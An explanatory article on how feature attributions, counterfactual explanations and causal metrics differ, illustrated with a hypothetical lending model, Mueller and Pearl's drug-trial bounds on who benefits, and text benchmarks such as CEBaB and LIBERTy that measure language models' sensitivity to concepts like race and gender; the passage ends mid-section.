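# Explaining single AI decisions with feature attributions and counterfactuals, and where causal metrics apply

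## What do attributions, counterfactuals and causal metrics each measure?

Lenders, hospitals and employers use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or an interview. Such a model takes in facts about a person, called features, and returns an output such as a risk score or a decision. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make these outputs understandable to people. Two of its most common tools are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution divides a single prediction among the features, giving each one a number. A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, that receives a different decision. Both are local explanations, meaning that they explain the model's output for one instance, or case, which consists of one input and the output it received.

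Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of treatments and policies, has many population-level causal metrics, which measure effects across a large number of people or things. The best known is the average treatment effect, the mean difference a treatment makes to an outcome across a population.

When a bank turns down an applicant, an attribution, a counterfactual or a causal metric could each be taken as "the reason". They measure different things, so their figures for the same applicant can all be correct even when they look incompatible.

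### One applicant, three answers

A hypothetical lender uses a model with three yes-or-no flags. The model adds 4 points for a recent default (a failure to repay an earlier loan), 1 point for high debt and 1 point for a short credit history. The lender denies the loan if the score is 5 or more. One applicant has all three flags, so she scores 6 and is denied.

A default alone gives an applicant 4 points, just short of the threshold, and the two smaller flags without a default add up to only 2. The lender therefore denies exactly those applicants who have a default and at least one other flag. This rule determines everything in the table except the average effect, which also depends on who applies. Among applicants, 20% have a recent default and half have a short history, independently of each other.

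| Measure | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, compared with an applicant who has no flags | How much of this denial goes to each flag? | Default 2/3, high debt 1/6, short history 1/6 |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the least that would have to differ for the lender to approve? | Remove the default, or remove both other flags |
| Average effect of high debt on denial | How much higher would the denial rate be if everyone had high debt than if no one did? | 0.10 |
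| Effect of high debt for this applicant | Would the decision differ without the high-debt flag? | 0 (no) |

An attribution always needs a reference to compare the applicant with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the method as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the input features, relative to that reference. Here the reference, called the baseline, is an applicant with no flags, whom the lender would approve. If a denial counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the three fractions add up to the difference of 1 between the two decisions. Each fraction is the average of what its flag contributes over every order in which the flags could be added.

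The counterfactual row uses a definition from *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020), in which a set of inputs explains a decision if changing the whole set changes the decision but changing only part of it does not. The default is one such set, because without it the applicant has 2 points and gets the loan. High debt and short history together are a second set. Removing either one alone leaves her with 5 points, which is still too many, but removing both leaves 4, which is low enough for approval. A program can find such sets by altering the inputs and rerunning the model. Both sets are valid explanations, though an applicant who cannot undo a default will probably care more about the second.

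High debt can change the decision only for applicants who would have exactly 4 points without it, meaning those with a default and a long history. They make up 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 of the pool. High debt turns their approval into a denial, an effect of 1, and changes nothing for the other 90%, so the mean effect is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10. The difference in denial rates gives the same figure. If every applicant had high debt, the lender would deny everyone with a default, or 20% of the pool. If no one had high debt, it would deny only those with both a default and a short history, or 10%.

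The applicant with three flags is not one of the people for whom high debt changes the lender's decision. She has 6 points with the high-debt flag and 5 without it, and the lender denies her either way.

High debt thus gets 1/6 as an attribution, 0 as an individual effect and 0.10 as an average effect, and all three are correct. The attribution compares her with someone who has no flags. It is above 0 because high debt triggers the denial in some of the orders in which her flags can be added. The individual effect compares her with herself without the high-debt flag. The average effect compares the whole pool with high debt and without it. It does not describe any single applicant, since each applicant's own effect is either 0 or 1. It also depends on who is in the pool. If 40% of applicants had a default instead of 20%, the average effect would be 0.20, even with the same model and the same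 two counterfactuals for this applicant.

The errors come from treating one measure as if it were another. An attribution of 1/6 to high debt does not mean there was a one-in-six chance that paying down the debt would have changed the decision. Similarly, an average effect of 0.10 does not mean that debt played a small part in her denial, because the average includes people for whom debt decided the outcome.

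### Individual, conditional and average effects

Statisticians define effects by means of potential outcomes. For each unit i (a person, a school, a loan application) there is an outcome Yᵢ(1) that would occur with the treatment and an outcome Yᵢ(0) that would occur without it. "Treatment" covers any cause under study, including a flag in a lender's file. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, sets out the three effects side by side, where E stands for the mean:

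- individual effect: τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)
- conditional average effect: τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], the mean among units with the same recorded characteristics x
- average effect: E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean over the whole population

With denial as the outcome and high debt as the treatment, the applicant's individual effect is 1 − 1 = 0, because she is denied with or without high debt. The conditional average depends on the characteristics used to define the group. Among applicants with a default it is 0.5, because half of them have a long history and high debt changes the decision only for that half. Among applicants with a short history it is 0. She belongs to both groups and to the full pool, where the average is 0.10. All three averages are correct, but two differ from her own effect. An average is guaranteed to match each member's effect only when the group shares everything relevant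 to the outcome. Such a group is easy to form here because there are only three flags and the rule is known.

For people, the conditional average effect rarely equals the individual effect, because some of what matters goes unrecorded. Vegetabile constructs a case in which the effect for each person is 1 + x + z, where researchers record x but not z. If z offsets x on average, the conditional average effect equals 1 for every value of x. A researcher would see a uniform benefit, but z varies so much that the treatment harms about 36% of people in the example. The estimate of the conditional average is sound, but many papers wrongly call it an estimate of the individual effect. No one can check the difference directly, because no person experiences both the treated and the untreated outcome.

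Even the phrase "the effect for this person" may be underspecified. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trial of a new school curriculum. The effect on one student's test score can vary with when the trial takes place and with chance on the day of the test, and errors in measuring the score make the effect harder to determine. The paper finds that, for the same unit, the effect can be positive under one definition and negative under another. The lender's model has none of these problems. It always gives the same decision for the same flags, so the applicant's 0 does not depend on the date.

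Causal theory treats questions about one case and questions about a population as different in kind. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a headache. Whether taking aspirin will cure a headache is a question about an intervention, and the answer averages over the unknown circumstances in which people take aspirin. Whether aspirin stopped my headache is a question about something that has already happened, so the answer has to hold the circumstances of that occasion fixed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for large language models. Editing a model's internal state and recording the average change over a set of prompts supports a claim about that set, but a claim about what the model would have output for one particular prompt needs stronger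 evidence.

### Questions about the model and questions about the world

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between model questions, about how the output depends on the input, and world questions, about what would happen to real people or things if something changed.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) formalizes the separation by giving each feature two variables, one for the person's true feature and one for the value entered into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can change the second and leave the first alone. This shows how the input causally affects the output, and the analyst doesn't need to know how the true features influence each other. In the lending case, the analyst sets the high-debt flag to "no" and runs the model again, even though the applicant still owes the money.

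If she actually paid it off, other things could change too. She might close her oldest account in the process and so shorten her credit history. And whether she would repay a new loan more reliably with less debt is a question that no number of runs can settle, because the model's output is a decision and repayment happens outside the computer. Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of question:

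| | One case | A population |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Would the lender's model have approved this applicant without the high-debt flag? | How much does the high-debt flag raise the denial rate among all applicants? |
| The world | Would this applicant have repaid the loan if she had owed less? | Do applicants repay more often when they owe less? |

The 0.10 is in the top right corner. It is a causal metric over a population, but it concerns the model, because the calculation switches one flag and holds the other two fixed. Anyone with the model and a list of applicants can compute both outcomes for every applicant and take the mean. Causal inference usually deals with the bottom row, where the hard problems are.

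Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same point about counterfactual explanations. They argue that finding the causes of a computer system's decision is easier than finding causes in nature, because one can change the system's inputs and observe the result. They add that this need not reveal anything about causes outside the system. Sarpong and Commey say that mistaking attributions for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

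Applicants have good reason to treat an explanation of the model as advice, since they want to know what to do. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that refuses a 32-year-old a loan and suggests that she raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to increase her yearly income from $50,000 to $55,000 and save the difference for two years. By then her balance will match the advice, but her income and age will have changed too. The bank's explanation was true of the model when only the balance changed, but whether her plan works depends on how the model treats a 34-year-old with a higher income.

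### Two fields, one word

Much of the confusion comes from the word "counterfactual", which causal inference and explainable AI both use. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares the two uses and defines a counterfactual, for both fields, as an IF-THEN statement whose IF part is untrue or unrealized and whose THEN part describes the potential outcome. Causal inference specifies the IF and estimates the THEN, such as what sales would have been without the advertising, while explainable AI starts with the THEN, usually a better decision, and searches for an IF that would produce it.

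Causal inference aims to estimate the effect of a treatment, often to help a policymaker decide whether to adopt it, while a counterfactual explanation aims to explain a prediction, often to the person affected. Shmueli and colleagues illustrate the difference with hiring. Whether race affects the probability of an interview is a causal question, and answering it requires a difference between outcomes. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a set of input values, such as by stating that a particular résumé would have led to an invitation had it listed Python and AI. Counterfactual explanations also apply to individuals. Causal inference ideally would too, but it falls back on averages because researchers can observe only one outcome per person.

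Their comparison labels the relationship in causal inference "causal" and the one in explainable AI "correlation", while Fernández-Loría and colleagues say a counterfactual explanation identifies the inputs that causally drive the decision. The apparent contradiction arises because the two papers describe different relationships. A model learns from past loans that debt is associated with default, which may or may not reflect a cause in the world. Once the model is in use, the debt flag does cause its output. The comparison also combines two distinctions by putting populations and the world in one column and single cases and the model in the other. That matches most practice, but a figure like the 0.10 fits neither column.

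Counterfactual explanations and causal inference differ most in their assumptions. A counterfactual explanation needs a given model that is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same result, which the lender can check in seconds. Some methods also need the training data or access to the model's internals. Causal inference from data about people typically needs four assumptions: that the treatment comes in only one version, that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, that people of every kind could have ended up either treated or untreated, and that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets treated is unrelated to how they would have fared. Suppose a lender wants to know whether debt relief improves repayment, but its loan officers have been offering relief to the customers they thought most likely to recover. The last assumption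 then fails, and the lender may not be able to tell from the repayment records.

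## Why can an average effect not settle a single case?

*Personalized decision making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2023) describes a hypothetical randomized trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The average effect on survival is zero. The drug might have no effect on anyone, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%, and the trial results would be the same in both cases.

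The difference may not matter to a policymaker, but it should matter to a patient. Suppose the drug also relieves pain. If it does nothing else, anyone can take it safely. If it kills one patient in ten but saves others, people with mild pain should avoid it, while someone in unbearable pain might take it in the hope of being among those it saves.

### The outcome no one observes

The trial cannot settle a single patient's case because, as with any treatment, no one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that are usually untestable.

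His "scientific solution" uses another observation in place of the missing outcome. Someone who switches on a light uses the darkness a moment earlier to judge how the room would look now with the switch off. This assumes that the room would have stayed dark and that nothing done earlier changed it. A laboratory can also compare two samples prepared to be identical. The approach works much better for equipment and computer models, which anyone with access can run twice, than for patients. A patient who died on the drug cannot then be given the placebo, and no other patient is quite like him.

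The "statistical solution" estimates the average effect over many units, some with the cause and some without, instead of the effect on one unit. Holland acknowledged that if effects vary a lot and only one unit matters, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". The average applies to a single unit only if the effect is the same for everyone. This is almost never possible when the outcome is life or death, because a drug either saves a person (an effect of 1), kills him (−1) or makes no difference (0).

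### The same average for men and women

Mueller and Pearl's main example is a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, it raises survival by 28 percentage points in both sexes. After its approval, a survey follows 2,000 women and 2,000 men who decide for themselves whether to take it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survival with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Trial: survival without the drug | 21% | 21% |
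| Survey: share who took the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Survey: survival among those who took it | 27% | 70% |
| Survey: survival among those who avoided it | 70% | 70% |

Such a survey is useful here because people who choose a drug differ from people who avoid it, although analysts normally distrust such surveys for that reason. If everyone survived when free to choose, whether or not they took the drug, then the drug with 10% deaths in both arms must affect some people, because some of those who died under random assignment would have survived if they had chosen for themselves.

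A patient benefits from the drug if she would survive with it and die without it, and it harms her if the reverse is true. In 2000 Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the tightest limits that a trial and a survey together can place on the share who benefit. Let S₁ be the survival rate in the trial with the drug, S₀ the rate without it, and S the overall survival rate in the survey, which is 39.9% for women and 70% for men. The share who benefit cannot be negative, and it must also satisfy every line of this table:

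| Limit on the share who benefit | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| At least S₁ − S₀ | 0.279 | 0.28 |
| At least S − S₀ | 0.189 | 0.49 |
| At least S₁ − S | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| At most S₁ | 0.489 | 0.49 |
| At most 1 − S₀ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| At most (took it and survived) + (avoided it and died) | 0.279 | 0.58 |
| At most S₁ − S₀ + (took it and died) + (avoided it and survived) | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound are both 0.279 for women and both 0.49 for men. The trial alone would have left a range of about 0.28 to 0.49 for either sex.

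When men choose for themselves whether to take the drug, 70% survive. Without the drug only 21% would, so at least 49% of men survive because they took it. The share cannot be higher, because only 49% survive on the drug. Among women, the drug can benefit only those who took it and survived (18.9% of all women) and those who avoided it and died (9%), which makes 27.9% at most. The average effect puts the minimum at 27.9% too.

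The average effect is the survival rate with the drug minus the rate without it. The first rate includes the people the drug saves, the second includes those it would kill, and both include those who would survive either way. The average effect is therefore the share who benefit minus the share harmed. So the share harmed is the share who benefit minus the average effect, which is zero among women and 0.49 − 0.28 = 0.21 among men.

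Holland suggested comparing subgroups as a partial check on whether an effect is constant. This drug passes that check for men and women because its average effect is the same in both groups, but it would kill a fifth of the men.

The method assumes consistency, meaning that a person responds to the drug the same way whether a trial assigns it or he chooses it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on this assumption, because taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations, and trials recruit by strict health criteria. The method also needs the survival rate in each arm of the trial. Mueller and Pearl (2023) say in a follow-up note, *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*, that medical trials rarely report more than the difference between the two rates. They also chose the example's figures so that floor and ceiling would meet, whereas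 real data usually leave a range.

### Was it the drug that saved him?

Even the 21% is a share of men. Mueller and Pearl say plainly that a patient cannot know which group she belongs to. Sometimes, though, it helps to know what a patient did and what happened next. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, define three "probabilities of causation", given here for the drug:

- The probability of necessity concerns patients who took the drug and survived. It is the probability that they would have died without it.
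- The probability of sufficiency concerns patients who went without the drug and died. It is the probability that the drug would have saved them.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of all patients who benefit, as computed above.

Explaining a past event usually requires the first probability, which also comes up in lawsuits over whether an exposure caused a disease. In the example, it equals 1 for both sexes. In the trial, 21% of people of each sex survive without the drug. In the survey, people who avoided the drug and survived also make up 21% of each sex (0.30 × 0.70). They account for everyone who would survive without the drug, so every taker who lived was saved by it.

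The probability of sufficiency is 0 for a man who avoided the drug and died, and 1 for a woman who did the same, which means the drug would have saved the woman but not the man. The average effect was the same for both sexes, so we must combine the trial with the survey to find this difference.

Knowing what causes what can narrow the limits further. Mueller and colleagues give an example of 700 patients, of whom 68% recovered with a drug and 54% without. Men recovered far more often than women and were more likely to take the drug. After adjustment for sex, the recovery rates are about 60% with the drug and 70% without, and the share who benefit could be anything from 0 to 29.7%. But 98% of the men who did not take the drug recovered, and only one of the 110 women who took it recovered. The drug can therefore have caused recovery in very few people of either sex, which lowers the upper limit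 to about 1%.

Some familiar statistics can be mistaken for answers to the single-case question. *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* criticizes misreadings of the "D-value", the probability that a random treated person does better than a random untreated one. In Mueller and Pearl's trial, the D-value is 0.49 × 0.79, or about 0.39, for both sexes, which overstates the share of women who benefit and understates the share of men. The "number needed to treat", the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one death, has a similar flaw. It is usually calculated as 1 divided by the average effect, which gives 3.6 for men. Mueller and Pearl object that "prevent" is a counterfactual word and that the divisor should be the share who benefit, which gives about 2.

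### Does a decision need to know who benefits?

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), the statisticians Dawid and Senn call Pearl's approach to treatment decisions "dangerously misguided" and defend ordinary statistical decision theory, which means assigning a value to each outcome and choosing the option with the highest expected value. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a man's expected value is 0.49 with the drug and 0.21 without it, so he should take it. Nobody has to estimate how many of the survivors would have lived anyway. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the counterfactual analysis of whom to treat "utterly meaningless".

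Pearl's side replies that people care about more than how many die. A patient or doctor may think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and an average effect cannot reflect that preference because it is just P(benefit) minus P(harm). In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) express the preference as a rule under which a doctor treats if P(benefit) > (1 + λ) × P(harm), where λ is the extra weight on harm. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary rule. Dawid and Senn use λ = 2 in their discussion, so each harm counts three times. For men, P(benefit) is 0.49 and 3 × P(harm) is 0.63, so the doctor withholds the drug, and 79% of the men die instead of 51%.

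The strongest objection to the counterfactual rule is that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen by it will in general let more people die (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023, *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*). Anyone who defends the rule has to accept 49 preventable deaths in every 100 men to avoid causing 21. Some people do believe killing is that much worse than letting die, but this is an ethical position that no trial can establish.

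The example does not really force that choice, because the men's own inclinations are informative. The drug raises survival from 0 to 70% among men inclined to take it and lowers survival from 70% to 0 among men inclined to avoid it. Both figures are average effects within narrower groups, and a doctor who knows them can treat only the first group. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove more generally that an analysis based on experiments and one based on counterfactuals will always agree on whether there is harm. Pearl's method is still useful as a warning that a group contains people who respond in opposite ways. Mueller and Pearl calculate that 70% of the men would survive if doctors could find a marker for those at risk.

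The two camps use different language, but in *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) describes Dawid's framework as compatible in many respects with causal graphs. The camps disagree about whether to reason about outcomes that no one could ever observe together.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) find a different problem with counting harms. They imagine three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis and rank six possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

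| Option | Outcomes, with rank |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms would move from nothing to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse for most patients than nothing. Counting patients can produce this circle because it treats a small gain like a large one. Ranking treatments by expected value cannot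 produce a circle, but the ranking depends on how much value one gives each outcome, and suitable values can produce any ranking of the three options. Sawant and Stensrud say the circle cannot arise when there are only two outcomes, so this objection does not apply to Mueller and Pearl's trial.

### If chance remains to the end

So far, each patient has been one of four types: saved by the drug, killed by it, bound to survive or bound to die. The type fixes what happens both with and without the drug, even if no one knows the type. Watson and Beckers instead use models in which chance can remain even after everything about the patient is settled. Given those settled facts, the patient recovers with probability b if treated and c if untreated, and the two outcomes are independent. The probability of benefit is therefore b(1 − c), and the probability of harm is c(1 − b).

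If chance is real, the Tian-Pearl limits stay the same without further assumptions, but it affects which assumptions make sense. The classical way to get a single figure is to assume that treatment harms no one. If chance is real, that requires every patient either to be certain of recovering with treatment or to have no chance of recovering without it. Watson and Beckers propose a weaker assumption, stochastic monotonicity, under which treatment never lowers any patient's chance of recovery.

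They apply it to the same trial rates, 49% and 21%, with a new survey. In this survey, 28% of people take the drug and recover, 42% take it and do not recover, 14% recover without it, and 16% neither take it nor recover. From the trial alone, the probability of harm could be as high as 21%. Adding the survey lowers that maximum to 16%, and assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers it to 11.5%. With λ = 2, a doctor should treat if the probability of harm is below 14%, so the assumption is enough to justify treatment. This also answers one part of Dawid and Senn's critique, that the data almost never identify the probability of harm exactly, because a doctor only needs to know whether it is below the threshold.

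Data can refute stochastic monotonicity but cannot confirm it. If it holds, the survival rate in the survey must lie between the two trial rates. In Mueller and Pearl's example, 70% of men in the survey survived, which is above the higher trial rate of 49%, so stochastic monotonicity fails for men.

"Harm" also means something weaker in these models. A useless drug that leaves every patient with a 50% chance of recovery has a probability of harm of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, because a patient could, by chance, fail to recover with it but recover without it. Watson and Beckers accept this and suggest giving harm less weight. If outcomes do depend on chance in this way, even complete knowledge of a patient who died will often give only a probability that he would otherwise have lived.

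### Cases that causal analysis cannot reach

Analysts sometimes cannot establish even these limits, because they do not agree on the causal graph, the diagram of which variables affect which. In the study of 700 patients, the drug looks helpful in the raw figures and harmful after adjustment for sex. The adjustment is right because sex comes before the choice of drug and affects both that choice and recovery. If the same numbers had come from sorting patients by a symptom that the drug produces, adjusting for it would have been wrong, because the symptom would be part of the drug's effect. Without agreement on the graph, the analysts could not say whether the drug helps on average, let alone whether it helped one patient.

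There may also be no comparable cases. A lender that has refused every applicant with a recent default has no record of how such people repay, and a patient with a rare combination of illnesses may have no counterpart in any trial. In the extreme case, the event happens only once, like the collapse of a particular bank, and there is no population to average over. Comparing the bank before and after a decision helps only if nothing else was changing, which is unlikely for a bank about to fail.

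It is hard to say what the treatment would be when the proposed cause is race or sex. Holland thought that a cause must be something the same unit could have gone without, so in his view schooling can cause a student's test score, but race and gender cannot. In a 2003 paper, quoted in the course notes *Causes*, he calls causes "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess". The practical worry is that "had this applicant been of another race" is vague. It might mean a different name on the form, or a different childhood in a different neighborhood, and these could lead to different decisions.

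Others do not restrict causes in this way. Holland notes that Hume and Mill allowed any phenomenon to be a cause, and an analyst can set any variable in Pearl's models. Taken strictly, Holland's rule also seems to mean that we cannot use causal inference to study racial discrimination, which is hard to accept.

Researchers often get around the problem by changing what a decision-maker perceives, for instance by sending employers identical résumés under different names. Changing the name is an ordinary treatment, and the experiment can show whether an employer discriminates at that step, but not how a lifetime of being treated as a member of one race affects a person's résumé. Mueller and Pearl's example avoids the dispute because sex only defines two groups there, and the drug is the cause.

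### What a complete causal model adds

Pearl answers the single-case question with a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how causes and unobserved noise produce each variable. His book *Causality* uses one to compute a counterfactual in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Suppose a student's test score equals 40, plus 2 points per hour of study, plus noise that averages zero across students. One student studied 5 hours and scored 62. What would she have scored with 10 hours?

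1. Abduction uses what happened to infer the noise. The equation gives 50 points for 5 hours, so her noise is 12. It stands for everything else about her and that day.
2. Action sets the hours to 10 and changes nothing else.
3. Prediction recomputes the score with her own noise: 40 + 20 + 12 = 72.

The score of 72 is specific to her, since the average student with 10 hours would score 60. But the calculation assumes that each extra hour would raise her own score by 2 points, which an average effect of 2 does not establish. If an hour adds 1 point for some students and 3 for others, her 62 is consistent with either effect, and with 10 hours she would have scored 67 or 77. The calculation also assumes that her noise would have been the same had she studied longer. A causal graph alone supports neither assumption, since it shows only that studying affects scores.

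In Mueller and Pearl's first drug example, "no effect on anyone" and "saves 10%, kills 10%" are two structural models with the same graph and the same trial results. A patient who got the drug and died would have died anyway under the first model, but would have lived without the drug under the second, because in that model the drug caused every death among those who took it. The three steps give an answer in each model, but no trial of the drug against the placebo, however large, can show which answer is right.

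## Which causal questions can be answered by running the model again?

With a deterministic model, an analyst can observe both the actual and the counterfactual outcome by running the model twice. The analyst can run the hypothetical lender's model on the applicant's file with the high-debt flag and again without it, so the applicant's individual effect of 0 is exact. The analyst needs no control group and does not have to infer any noise, because the model has none.

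Explaining a single output in this way is a causal analysis of the model only. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, point out that the input always causes the prediction but rarely causes the attribute the model is meant to predict.

Running the model twice answers a causal question only if the analyst knows what to enter the second time. This is trivial for three flags, but for a personal statement or a doctor's letter, working out the second input is most of the work.

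### Effects of a concept in a text

No one can flip a switch in a personal statement to make its author ten years older. Her age may show in a date, a job title or a turn of phrase. Researchers call a property like this a concept, and they measure its effect on a model's output with two quantities that mirror the average effect and the individual effect. For a model f and a change in concept C from c to c′, they are:

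- causal concept effect (CaCE): E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]
- individual causal concept effect (ICaCE): E[f(X) | do(C = c′, ℰ = ε)] − f(x)

X stands for any text and x for the actual one. The "do" means that someone sets the concept to a value, rather than selecting texts that already have it. ε is everything else that went into x, such as who wrote it and in what circumstances. CaCE averages over ε, while ICaCE holds it fixed.

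The model returns a probability for each class, so both effects are lists with one number per class. Suppose a screening model takes a candidate's statement and returns probabilities of 0.2 that she is weak, 0.5 that she is qualified and 0.3 that she is outstanding. For the statement she would have written with more work experience, it returns 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The ICaCE of the extra experience is the second list minus the first, or (−0.1, 0, +0.1).

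The subtraction is easy, but she wrote only one statement. The unobserved outcome has come back as an unobserved input.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) introduced the individual version in *CEBaB* and had crowdworkers write the missing texts. The crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different, which made 15,089 texts in all. The researchers ran sentiment models on the originals and the rewrites, and tested whether explanation methods could predict the difference in the models' outputs. Most methods could not beat a simple baseline that used another real review with the right combination of qualities instead of the rewrite.

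A crowdworker can only guess what the diner would have written, though, so the "true" effects in this benchmark are approximations too.

### Texts with known causes

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid the guess by generating the texts from a structural causal model. A program first draws a value for each concept, using an equation that combines the concept's causes with random noise. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes a text of about 300 words that expresses these values, using a persona (such as a hobby or an anecdote) and a template that fixes the text's structure.

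To produce a counterfactual, the program sets one concept to a new value, uses the same noise to recompute every concept that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again from the same persona and template. This is Pearl's three-step procedure, except that the program recorded the noise and doesn't have to infer it. GPT-4o always picks the most probable next word, so the writing step adds no randomness.

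| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with a personnel officer | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | The disease | 932 |
| CV screening | An applicant's personal statement | Weak, qualified or outstanding | 998 |

The benchmark tests eight explanation methods on five models, all now old. Three of the models (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) had extra training on the generated texts, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o had none.

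Each method that explains single cases gets two scores. The error distance averages three measures of how far the method's estimate is from the actual ICaCE, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often the method correctly ranks the effects of two possible changes to the same text, such as a different race and a different education, for each class. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

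| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | Finds similar texts with the new concept value, using a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Finds texts with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Finds texts whose other predicted concepts agree | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Sentence matching | Finds similar texts, using a general-purpose model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
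| Pre-trained matching | The same, using DeBERTa without extra training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | Asks a language model to edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | Removes the concept from the model's internal values | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, explains only whole datasets. Even fine-tuned matching correctly identified all three of a dataset's most influential concepts in only one of the three examples Toker and colleagues show.

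The best methods use matching, which compares a text with a similar real text by someone else who has the other concept value. Having a language model edit the text seems closer to the definition of an individual effect, but here the editor, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranked effects no better than chance. Editing had beaten matching on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues think it did well there because human editors had written the reference texts, and a language model edits much as they do. Here the reference follows from equations.

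That comparison is somewhat unfair to the editor, because the matching methods search 500 texts from the same generator and the editor uses none of them. The researchers may also have given it the wrong instructions. They say that it did best when told to hold a concept's causes fixed and let its consequences vary, but in their results on three models it did slightly better when told to hold everything else fixed (an error distance of 0.54 against 0.57). Neither point accounts for the gap of 0.2 in error distance.

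The matching method wins, but its lead depends heavily on which model it explains. On DeBERTa, its error distance is 0.16 and the runner-up's is 0.34, but the method is built on a DeBERTa trained for the same task, so it is explaining a model very similar to its own. On GPT-4o, the lead is smaller, with error distances of 0.48 and 0.52.

### Are some models insensitive to race and gender?

Toker and colleagues use the same pairs of texts to measure how strongly a concept affects each model's output. They add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and average these sums over the texts. The last row shows the concept's effect according to the equations.

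| Model | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age | CV: race | CV: gender | CV: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Effect in the equations | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

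They conclude that proprietary language models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers reduced this sensitivity through training. The CV columns fit this conclusion, but GPT-4o is the only proprietary model tested, and in the violence data it reacts to race more strongly than any other model.

Another possible explanation is that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o never trained on these texts, in which the equations make race and gender matter. Both models also react less than the other three to a headache or general weakness in the disease data, and no developer would have trained away a reaction to those symptoms.

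### When one change brings others with it

Even a correct sensitivity score for gender does not show how a model reacts to gender alone. One of the equations in the violence data assigns a nurse's department:

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise), limited to the range 0 to 3

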